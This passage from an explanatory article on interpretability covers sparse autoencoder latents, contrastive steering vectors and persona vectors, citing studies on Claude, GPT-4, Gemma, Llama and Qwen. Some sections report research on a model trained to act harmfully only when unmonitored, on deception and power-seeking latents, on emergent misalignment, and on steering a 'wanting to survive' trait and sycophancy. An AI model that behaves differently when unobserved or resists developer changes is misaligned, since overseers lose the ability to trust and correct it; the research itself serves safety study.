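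Other latents respond to patterns that a list of keywords would miss. One is active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not on the same typo in English walking directions. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid function arguments. Another is active on the names of functions that add numbers. This includes functions that only call another function, as long as that function adds rather than multiplies.

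The researchers also found a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they wouldn't have thought to look for. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, Claude replied that it had, although a transformer can't do this. The latent was active just before the reply. Raising it to twice its highest observed strength made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Contrast pairs for dishonesty might well have produced a useful direction, but probably not one for inner conflict.

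To find latents for a chosen concept, the researchers usually ran a few prompts about it and kept the latents that were active on all of them. They often removed any that were also active on unrelated prompts. So people use contrasts with dictionaries too, but to choose among existing directions.

This can work with very few examples. For seven concepts, the researchers found a latent using one or two examples, then computed a difference in means from the same examples, adding a negative example where they had none. Steering with the latent worked for all seven concepts, while steering with the difference in means worked for only two. The researchers pointed out that contrastive methods may do as well or better with more examples. More examples are usually available, and a later section on editing covers that case.

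### Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent

To test what a latent does to the output, Anthropic's researchers clamped it. At every token, they did the following:

1. Encode the activation *x* into latents *z*, decode these into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
2. Replace the strength $z_i$ of the chosen latent with a fixed value *c*, leaving the other latents alone.
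3. Decode the changed latents, add *e* back, and let the model continue from the result.

All the other latents cancel out, so the new activation is

$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

In the two-dimensional example from the earlier sections, the French statute has the activation (0.5, 0.87), and the autoencoder reconstructs it as (0.25, 0.43), leaving an error of (0.25, 0.44). Raising the French latent from 0.5 to 2 changes the reconstruction to (1.75, 0.43). Adding the error gives (2, 0.87), which is the original activation plus 1.5 times the French direction, (1, 0). Clamping with the error term is therefore ordinary steering along a latent's direction, by an amount that depends on how active the latent already was.

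When the researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed strength, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had labelled this latent only from inputs that activate it, yet the label matched the effect of clamping it on a prompt where it was inactive. Since the autoencoder's training does not use the model's output, this is good evidence that adding this direction causes bridge-related text.

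The experiment is much weaker evidence about how Claude normally produces text about the bridge. Activations ten times the maximum never occurred in the data, and the model might respond to them unusually. The researchers generally had to go outside the normal range to get interesting results, and at around 100 times the maximum the model typically produced nonsense. They suspected that a single latent has to be so strong because related latents are normally active with it. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, other active latents respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", and to famous landmarks. The experiment also doesn't show that this direction is a basic unit of the model, because a slightly different one might have had the same effect.

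### From latents to computations

Setting a latent to zero where it is naturally active is a better test of what the model normally uses. Claude 3 Sonnet correctly completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". Anthropic's researchers set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are roughly the steps a person would take. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

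Looking at the most active latents would have missed most of this. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and the California latent was 97th. Because removing latents one by one takes a separate run of the model for each, the researchers also used a faster estimate called attribution:

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

Here *g* is the gradient, which measures how fast the difference between the scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany" changes as the activation moves in each direction. In two worked examples, a latent's attribution had a correlation of 0.81 with the effect of removing it, compared with 0.12 for the latent's strength. The researchers admitted that the Kobe Bryant prompt was somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the method mostly found latents for the input or output words.

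A dictionary for one layer can't show how the model computed that layer's latents. Transcoders are meant to fill this gap. As McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a transcoder takes the input of a neuron layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output through a few active latents. If researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is linear and equals the first latent's strength times the dot product of its decoder column with the later latent's encoder row. Researchers can then trace a prediction back to the words of the prompt by drawing an attribution graph, with the active latents as points and the larger effects as arrows. Cross-layer transcoders cover all the neuron layers together, because a model may spread one feature over several layers. However, the graph describes the transcoder's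 imitation of the model, and because the attention patterns are fixed, it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

### GPT-4 and the open dictionaries

Gao and colleagues trained their dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. They wanted to know whether the dictionary contained features one would expect a good dictionary to have, such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. The best latents predicted the answers better than the best coordinates of the residual stream did, and they improved during training even though training didn't use the answers.

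They also measured side effects in GPT-2 Small. Setting one latent to zero affected the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of the possible next tokens, while zeroing a coordinate of the residual stream affected about 60 percent. Wider dictionaries generally did better on both tests.

Outside researchers could not run these experiments on Claude or GPT-4, and few could afford to train a full set of dictionaries for an open model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) therefore released *Gemma Scope*, a set of JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model, with standard quality scores for each autoencoder. Most were for the base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

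The successor, by McDougall and colleagues, covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents for the residual stream, the attention output and the output of the neuron layer. At four layers of each model, the widest dictionary for the residual stream has a million latents. McDougall and colleagues also made versions of all these dictionaries for the chat models, by fine-tuning the dictionaries on the chat models' own replies to users' prompts. The release includes transcoders for every layer, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, because the number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers. By then, the team had lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

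*Qwen-Scope* (2026), one of the year's large open releases, covers every layer of seven Qwen models. Its dictionaries for Qwen3-30B-A3B have about 128,000 latents at each of 48 layers, or some six million in total, and those for the chat version of Qwen3.5-27B have about 80,000 at each of 64 layers. Each dictionary is far narrower than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI trained in 2024. Open releases have mostly grown by covering more models and more layers, and greater width doesn't always help. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that dictionaries of 65,000 latents for the attention outputs preserved the model's predictions less consistently than dictionaries of 16,000.

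### Coverage and other limits

Even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how often it appeared in text. The chance passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which is a little less than once in 12 million tokens for a dictionary with 12 million live latents. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to reach that 50 percent chance.

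The reconstruction can still capture a concept that has no latent of its own. The researchers noted that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. But someone searching the dictionary for New York City would not find a latent for it. Wider dictionaries also split concepts into more latents. San Francisco had one latent in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest.

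Anthropic's researchers thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found. Finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet, so they concluded that the field needed far more efficient methods. They also had no direct measure of success to train for. Gao and colleagues reported that many activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, still had no single clear meaning. They had also trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

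A more serious gap for safety work is that Anthropic's researchers mostly tested whether the right concept was present when a latent was active. They had trouble measuring how reliably a latent is active when its concept is present. Without that measurement, an inactive deception latent is only weak evidence that a model isn't being deceptive. An active one doesn't prove deception either, since the model may just be processing a story about a liar. The researchers did find latents for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, and clamping some of the safety-related latents changed Claude's behaviour as their labels predicted. But they said they had not shown that any of these latents were useful for safety.

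## The case for contrastive methods: start from a behaviour and find its direction

People who inspect a model often know in advance which behaviour worries them. If they have examples with and without that behaviour, they can compute its direction from the model's activations, even if no sparse autoencoder has a latent for it. The direction also draws on the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

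Finding a direction with contrastive methods takes little data and compute. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of steering and detection methods, used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, or less than a cent for the whole set. Computing a direction can take less than five minutes on one GPU, whereas training a large autoencoder takes billions of tokens. Even *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which is mostly about how such directions fail, notes that they usually need less data than fine-tuning and don't change the model's weights.

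One or two examples may be too few, as in the test on Claude 3 Sonnet in the previous section, but a few dozen are often enough.

### Building contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two inputs or replies that differ, as far as possible, only in the behaviour of interest. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. In one question, the developers would like the model to use more slang, and the model can consent by answering (A) or refuse by answering (B). The researchers append "(A)" to one copy of the question and "(B)" to another, run the model on both, and subtract one activation from the other. Everything before the letter is identical, so it cancels. The difference between the letters also cancels when the results are averaged across questions, if each letter marks the behaviour in half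 of them.

To find a direction for honesty, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, varied the instruction instead. They gave a chat model the same question and reply twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. Since the reply is the same both times, its wording and length can't affect the difference. For a concept such as truthfulness, they put different texts into a template that asks how truthful each one is.

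Other researchers let the model write its own replies under two opposing instructions. These replies show the behaviour as the model produces it, but the two sets may also differ in length, tone and topic. The examples in *AxBench* aren't matched. The replies with a concept answer different questions from the replies without it, and Wu and colleagues reused the second set for every concept to save money.

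### Choosing the token and the layer

Researchers also have to choose which tokens to read the activations at. Panickssery and colleagues read at the answer letter. For concepts, Zou and colleagues normally read at the last token of the prompt, just before the model predicts its answer. For behaviours such as honesty, they read at every token of the reply, because the model has to keep up the behaviour as it writes. Averaging the activations over the whole reply is also common.

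To choose the layer, Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector at each one, added it to the activations there, and measured how much the answers to 50 new questions changed. The effect was largest around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. They also found that activations for the two kinds of answer start to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the model, often suddenly from one layer to the next.

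A vector from layer 13 also worked when applied at other layers, and it worked better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by then. If so, the best layer for detecting a behaviour can be too late for changing it.

### Difference in means

Let $h^+$ be the activations with the behaviour and $h^-$ the activations without it. The difference in means is

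$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum h^+ \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum h^-$$

The direction's dot product with a new activation measures how much of the behaviour is present. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark call this method mass-mean probing and report that it identifies directions for truth better than other linear probes do.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Two flattering replies have activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two frank replies both have (1, 0). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 0), and subtracting the frank average from the flattering one gives the direction (3, 1).

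Suppose the second coordinate tracks the length of the reply. The flattering replies in this sample happened to be longer, so the direction includes length as well as flattery. A very long but frank reply at (1, 7) gets a reading of 3 + 7 = 10, while a short flattering reply at (3, 0) gets only 9. Adding the vector to the model's activations would make its replies longer as well as more flattering.

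Matched pairs remove this problem. If the researcher compares each flattering reply with a frank one of the same length, the frank activations are both (1, 1), and the direction is (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0). Length can still vary from pair to pair. If one pair has activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), and another has (5, 2) and (1, 2), the differences are (2, 0) and (4, 0), which again average to (3, 0).

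Pairing examples helps because it balances the two sets on whatever the members of each pair share. Balancing the sets as a whole would work just as well, because the average of the differences within pairs always equals the difference between the two sets' averages. Either way, the researcher has to think of a property such as length before they can balance it.

One way to check a direction is to test it on cases other than those used to find it. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) sets out such a test for 25 models. If a difference in means captures grammaticality, it should work across different kinds of grammatical error, but it should not track sentence properties that only correlate with grammaticality.

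A difference in means can also miss a behaviour. If the behaviour pushes an activation coordinate to 3 on half the examples and to −3 on the other half, and the coordinate is 0 otherwise, its average is 0 with or without the behaviour. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, recover some of these signals by mapping activations into a larger space through a random non-linear function. In that space, a difference in spread can show up as a difference in averages.

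### Alternatives to averaging

Finding a direction by difference in means requires only two averages and no training. Most other methods train a vector by gradient descent.

| Method | What it finds | Trained? | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | The gap between two averages | No | Yes |
| First principal component | The direction in which paired differences spread most | No | Only to choose the sign and layer |
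| Linear probe | The weights of a classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Contrast-consistent search | A classifier that gives opposite answers to opposite statements | Yes | Only to choose the sign |
| Trained steering vector | A vector that makes chosen texts more likely | Yes | Target texts |
| ReFT-r1 | One vector for both detection and steering | Yes | Texts with the concept |

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most around their average. Zou and colleagues compute it for the differences within pairs, after reversing the sign of every second difference. Without the reversal, subtracting the average would remove the part that the differences share, which is the part the method is meant to find. In the example with unequal lengths, the differences are (2, 1) and (4, 1), and subtracting their average, (3, 1), leaves (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Reversing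 the second difference gives (2, 1) and (−4, −1), and subtracting their average, (−1, 0), leaves (3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first principal component then points along (3, 1), as the difference in means does.

Averaging the differences and taking their first principal component give different directions when the pairs differ a lot in something irrelevant. Take four pairs with differences of (2, 5), (2, 5), (2, −5) and (2, −5). The average is (2, 0), because the mismatches in the second coordinate cancel, but the first principal component is (0, 1), the direction of the mismatch. Zou and colleagues found that the principal component method can work better when the members of a pair are similar apart from the target concept. When Wu and colleagues paired activations at random in *AxBench*, this method detected concepts far less reliably than difference in means did.

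Contrastive methods need very few examples if the examples are well chosen. Zou and colleagues typically used between 5 and 128. They tested three Llama 2 chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under the standard scoring, which picks the answer the model gives the highest probability, the models chose the true answer 32 percent of the time on average. Scoring the answers with a truthfulness direction instead raised this to 61 percent. Finding that direction took five examples, and choosing its sign and layer took five more.

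**Linear probes.** A probe learns whatever weights best separate the labelled examples, and these may not point along the difference in means. Pham and colleagues explain that the two directions agree when activations within each group spread equally in all directions. Otherwise, the best classifier gives more weight to coordinates with little spread. Suppose the difference in means is (3, 1), and the variance within each group is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The classifier divides each entry by its variance, which gives weights of (0.33, 1). In the flattery example, this classifier would rely mainly on length, because length separates the two groups more cleanly. It might classify similar data very accurately, but its weights would be a poor vector to add to the model.

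**Contrast-consistent search.** Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model represents as true without telling the method which statements are true. Labels from people could carry over people's mistakes, and for some questions nobody knows the answer. Their method works as follows:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and record the model's activation for each.
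2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes the effect of the words themselves.
3. Train a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No".

The training loss, averaged over all questions, is

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could satisfy this term by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises that. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. With 0 and 0, it is 1 + 0 = 1.

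The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false, so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of one model's prompt cut the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy stayed high, at 83.8 percent.

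This is good evidence that a model's activations can contain correct answers that the model doesn't output, but weaker evidence that the method finds knowledge in particular. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that step 2 removes the most prominent difference between the statements, but the next most prominent difference may not be whether they are true. Any property that flips between the two statements can satisfy the loss.

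**Trained steering vectors.** Researchers can also train a vector directly for its effect on the output. They freeze the model, add a vector *w* to its activations, and adjust *w* by gradient descent to maximise

$$\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid \text{earlier tokens};\; h_i \to h_i + w)$$

where $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of a text that shows the behaviour. This needs no examples without the behaviour, which makes it useful when nobody can build a proper contrast set.

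*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes such a case, using a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful options in fictional scenarios only when the scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it. The rules allowed vectors to be trained only on monitored scenarios, in which the model behaved well. Those researchers had tried contrastive activation addition under these rules and got a vector that caused harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it. A vector trained on a single monitored scenario did much better. Adding it made the model choose the harmful option in 93 percent of the monitored scenarios, and subtracting it made the model choose the harmless one in 83 percent of the unmonitored ones. However, these figures are for the best of several vectors, and the results depended a lot on the training scenario.

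**ReFT-r1.** Wu and colleagues designed rank-1 representation fine-tuning, or ReFT-r1, to learn a single vector *w* that works for both detection and steering. For each token's activation $h_i$, it computes a strength as a sparse autoencoder's latent would:

$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

During training, it averages the *k* largest strengths in the text and adds that multiple of *w* to every activation. The loss is

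$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid \text{earlier tokens, with the edit}) + \lambda \sum_{i \,\notin\, \text{top } k} a_i$$

The first term favours a vector that, when added to the activations, makes text with the concept more likely. The second pushes the strength towards zero on all but *k* tokens. ReFT-r1 resembles an autoencoder with one latent, except that the latent is trained to help predict text about a chosen concept rather than to help reconstruct activations.

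Wu and colleagues also trained two sets of vectors for 16,000 concepts, one with ReFT-r1 and one with difference in means. These labelled dictionaries are as large as those of some sparse autoencoders, and adding a new concept doesn't require retraining the rest. However, methods that start from a concept still need a person or another system to propose it, and Wu and colleagues took their list from automatic labels for Gemma Scope's latents.

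### Adding a vector and projecting it out

Once researchers have a vector *v*, the simplest edit is to add a multiple of it to the activation *h*:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it. The shift is the same whether or not the behaviour was already present, whereas the shift from clamping depends on how active the latent already was. Zou and colleagues also tried adapting the shift to each input by running the model on it under two opposing instructions and adding the difference between the activations. This gave much stronger control than a fixed vector, but it takes extra computation for every input.

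The other common edit projects the direction out. If *v* has length 1, the activation becomes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Removing the clean flattery direction (1, 0) from the activation (5, 1) gives (5, 1) − 5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1), which leaves the length coordinate unchanged. With the contaminated direction (3, 1), scaled to (0.95, 0.32), the reading is 5.06 and the activation becomes (0.2, −0.6). This edit removes most of the flattery but also pushes length below its level in the frank replies.

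Even the clean projection removes slightly too much. In the example, frank replies have a first coordinate of 1, but projection sets it to 0. Removing a direction completely therefore doesn't necessarily restore the model's usual state without the behaviour.

Adding the vector tests whether it can produce the behaviour, and projecting it out tests whether the behaviour depends on the vector. Zou and colleagues also recommend removing the concept completely and then restoring only the direction, to see how much of the behaviour comes back.

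### Early steering experiments

The modern use of these edits took shape in 2023. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on each of LLaMA-7B's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The best probe reached 83 percent accuracy, although the model itself gave true answers only about 32 percent of the time. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output towards truth at every token the model generated.

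On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Informativeness matters because a model can avoid all falsehoods by answering "I have no comment", and stronger steering made that answer more common. The same vectors raised accuracy on three other sets of questions by between 1.5 and 4.7 percentage points.

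Li and colleagues also compared different directions for the same edit on LLaMA-7B, choosing the best strength for each.

| Direction | Truthful and informative (%) |
|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4 |
| Linear probe | 34.8 |
| Difference in means | 42.3 |

This fits the argument that a good detector can be a poor vector to add. But the difference in means also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more than the others did, and all the scores come from one model and one benchmark. When each method could use only 5 percent of the questions, putting example answers in the prompt scored 49.5 percent, the intervention scored 43.5 percent, and using both scored 51.4 percent.

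In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used only one pair of prompts. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on "Love" and "Hate", for example, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds a multiple of the result to the activations for a new prompt. With a vector for weddings, more than 90 percent of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without it. Toxicity was harder to change. The average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 on OPT, an older open model, and the text became less fluent. On Llama 3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

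A vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy because the prompts differ in more than the intended way. Panickssery and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors from hundreds of question pairs and added the result at every token after the user's prompt, a method they call contrastive activation addition. The table covers four of the seven behaviours they tested and gives the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer showing each behaviour.

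| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes by its developers | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Making up facts | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Flattery | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The flattery vector had little effect on the score, and adding it lowered the score slightly. In the 7-billion-parameter model, though, adding the vector made free-form answers more flattering, while fine-tuning on the same multiple-choice questions did not. A vector could also add to the effect of a prompt. An instruction to accept changes raised the score for that behaviour to 0.79 alone and to 0.93 with the vector.

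Panickssery and colleagues concluded that steering did little harm to the model's general abilities, but I think their figures are less reassuring. They tested it on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with two options per question, so random guessing scores 0.5. The unedited model scored 0.63, and the edited versions between 0.57 and 0.65. Subtracting the vector for making up facts did the most harm, removing nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

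### Refinements in 2026

Recent work keeps the difference in means but tries to remove its side effects. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, address the problem in the length example without needing anyone to match the pairs. They use examples of several concepts at once. For the target concept, they measure how far its average lies from the average of all the concepts. They then look for directions along which the target's activations spread widely but the other concepts' don't. These are the leading eigenvectors of

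$$S_{target} - r\,\bar{S}_{others}$$

where each *S* is a matrix recording how widely a concept's activations spread in every direction around the common average, and *r* sets how strongly to penalise spread in the other concepts. Projecting the target's vector onto these directions discards the rest. If replies for the other concepts vary a lot in length, the flattery vector (3, 1) becomes roughly (3, 0). The whole calculation needs no gradient descent.

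To test this, they planted a confound by drawing about 90 percent of the examples from one topic. An ordinary vector then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with that topic's direction, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Projection reduced the similarity to 0.07. The planted topic cut the ordinary vector's steering score by 46 percent, but the projected vector's by only 12 percent. The method also beat six other ways of steering activations in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. But it can only remove a confound if the other concepts vary along it too. For example, length would stay in the flattery vector if all the other replies were equally long.

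In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) instead changed where the vector is added. They suspected that steering makes text incoherent because adding a vector to the residual stream, which carries everything the model has computed so far, disturbs unrelated information. So they traced where the vectors for six styles of behaviour, including humour and flattery, arise in two models. In each model, three attention heads in a single layer contributed most of each of the six vectors. Adding a vector only at these heads produced the behaviour with much less loss of coherence than adding it to the residual stream.

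In the same experiments, MMLU scores changed by no more than half a percent for nearly all the behaviours, even at steering strengths where the model's text had already become incoherent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers, so using it to measure side effects can easily miss damage that builds up over a long reply.

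## Contrastive directions for character traits

Researchers have developed contrastive directions furthest for character traits, such as a tendency to flatter users or make up facts. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the process of finding these directions, so that a researcher only has to supply a trait's name and a short description. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work, which the company's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. A persona is the character that a chatbot plays, by default a helpful assistant, and a persona vector is a direction for one of that character's traits.

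### From a trait's name to a vector

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the same pipeline for ten personality traits and describe its steps:

1. A language model reads the description and writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's first message. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other discourages it.
2. The language model also writes a scoring guide and 40 questions likely to bring out the trait. Half the questions are for building the vector and half for testing it.
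3. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. A judge, which is another language model, scores how strongly a reply shows the trait, from 0 to 100.
4. The researchers average the activations over each reply and compute the difference in means between replies with the trait and replies without it.
5. They do this at many layers and keep the vector from the layer where steering works best.

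Because both sets of replies answer the same questions, differences in topic largely cancel, although differences in length may not.

Chen and colleagues tested the pipeline on two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They focused on "evil", sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making things up), but also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding the evil vector made a model write about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy and hallucination vectors also had the expected effects.

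The vectors can also help predict a trait before the model expresses it. Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the activations along the trait's vector just before the model began its reply. This measurement predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait.

### Predicting what training will change

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can change a model's character in unintended ways. In one case, called emergent misalignment, training a model to write insecure code made it malicious on unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues built datasets with similar effects. One contained wrong answers to maths problems, and models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Across their datasets, the shift in a model's activations along a persona vector after fine-tuning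 correlated strongly with the change in the corresponding trait.

Persona vectors can also identify such data before training. For a prompt *x* with a training reply *y*, let *y′* be the reply the model would have written itself, *h* the average activation over a reply, and *v* the persona vector scaled to length 1. The projection difference is

$$\big(h(x, y) - h(x, y')\big) \cdot v$$

If the training reply scores 3 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own reply scores 1, the difference is 2, and training on this example should make the model more sycophantic. If both score 3, the difference is 0, because the training reply is flattering but no more so than the model's own.

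Chen and colleagues tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million real chatbot conversations. Models fine-tuned on the samples with the highest projection differences showed more of the trait than models fine-tuned on random samples, and those fine-tuned on the lowest usually showed less. This held even after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining samples would not have looked suspicious to a person. For example, requests for romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy, and replies to vague questions encouraged hallucination. This is good evidence that, at least for these three traits, the vectors capture more than a judge can detect in the text.

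### Adding an unwanted trait during training

One way to undo an unwanted change is to subtract the persona vector whenever the fine-tuned model runs. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced the trait but could also lower the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Their alternative, preventative steering, adds the vector only during fine-tuning. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The added vector supplies some of the shift toward the trait that the training data would otherwise produce, so the weights change less in that direction, and the vector's contribution is gone once it is removed.

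Suppose a model's replies have an average reading of 1 along the sycophancy vector, and the replies in the training set have a reading of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model's own reading is 3, and the model stays sycophantic after training. If the training code adds 2 along the vector at every token, the activations already fit the flattering replies, and changing the weights in that direction no longer reduces the loss. When the code stops adding the vector after training, the reading goes back to 1. If the code had added only 1, training would have changed the weights to add the other 1, and the final reading would be 2.

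This explanation assumes that the vector captures everything flattering about the training replies. Whatever it misses, the weights still have to learn.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, preventative steering limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU. In a preliminary test, they also fine-tuned a model on harmless data (correct answers to medical questions) while adding the evil vector. The steered model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 68.8 after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.4 before fine-tuning.

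MMLU can miss other kinds of damage. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on three models and also measured whether they complied with harmful requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, levels of the trained trait were 89 to 100 percent. The table gives the levels after fine-tuning with the strongest preventative steering tested. Its last column gives the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench set that succeeded after fine-tuning on the hallucination data, first without steering and then with it.

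| Model | Sycophancy (%) | Hallucination (%) | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

Steering with the hallucination vector therefore changed the models' refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was an improvement, perhaps because fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened refusals and steering counteracted this. The sycophancy vector had smaller, mixed effects. On Llama, the share of successful HarmBench requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test fell. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths, so they did not reveal these changes. Each result comes from a single training run.

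Tang and colleagues' figures don't show which correction is better. They subtracted vectors only from the original models, which had much less of each trait to remove. Subtraction brought the traits below 6 percent in those models and usually left the text coherent, but coherence fell to 40 percent when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama.

Another possible drawback is that the model fails to learn what the training data was meant to teach. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inoculation Adapters* with data that showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one of nine setups, the data was harmful advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming generally malicious.

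They compared preventative steering with several other methods, two of which also supply the unwanted trait during training. Inoculation prompting uses an instruction, and an inoculation adapter uses a small, removable set of extra weights. The training loss started lower with an adapter attached, which fits the explanation that supplying the trait leaves less for the model to learn. On average, one version of the adapter preserved the wanted trait about as well as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. But the margins of error were wide, and methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often preserved less of the wanted one. Preventative steering also worked in two of three setups where instructions failed to bring out the unwanted trait, and inoculation prompting did badly in those.

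### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector covers one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar pipeline to study whole characters and how they relate to a chatbot's default persona. They listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and studied three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 replies. A judge sorted the replies by whether the model played the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately, which produced between 377 and 463 role vectors for each model. They computed the principal components, the directions along which these vectors vary most. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70 percent of the variation.

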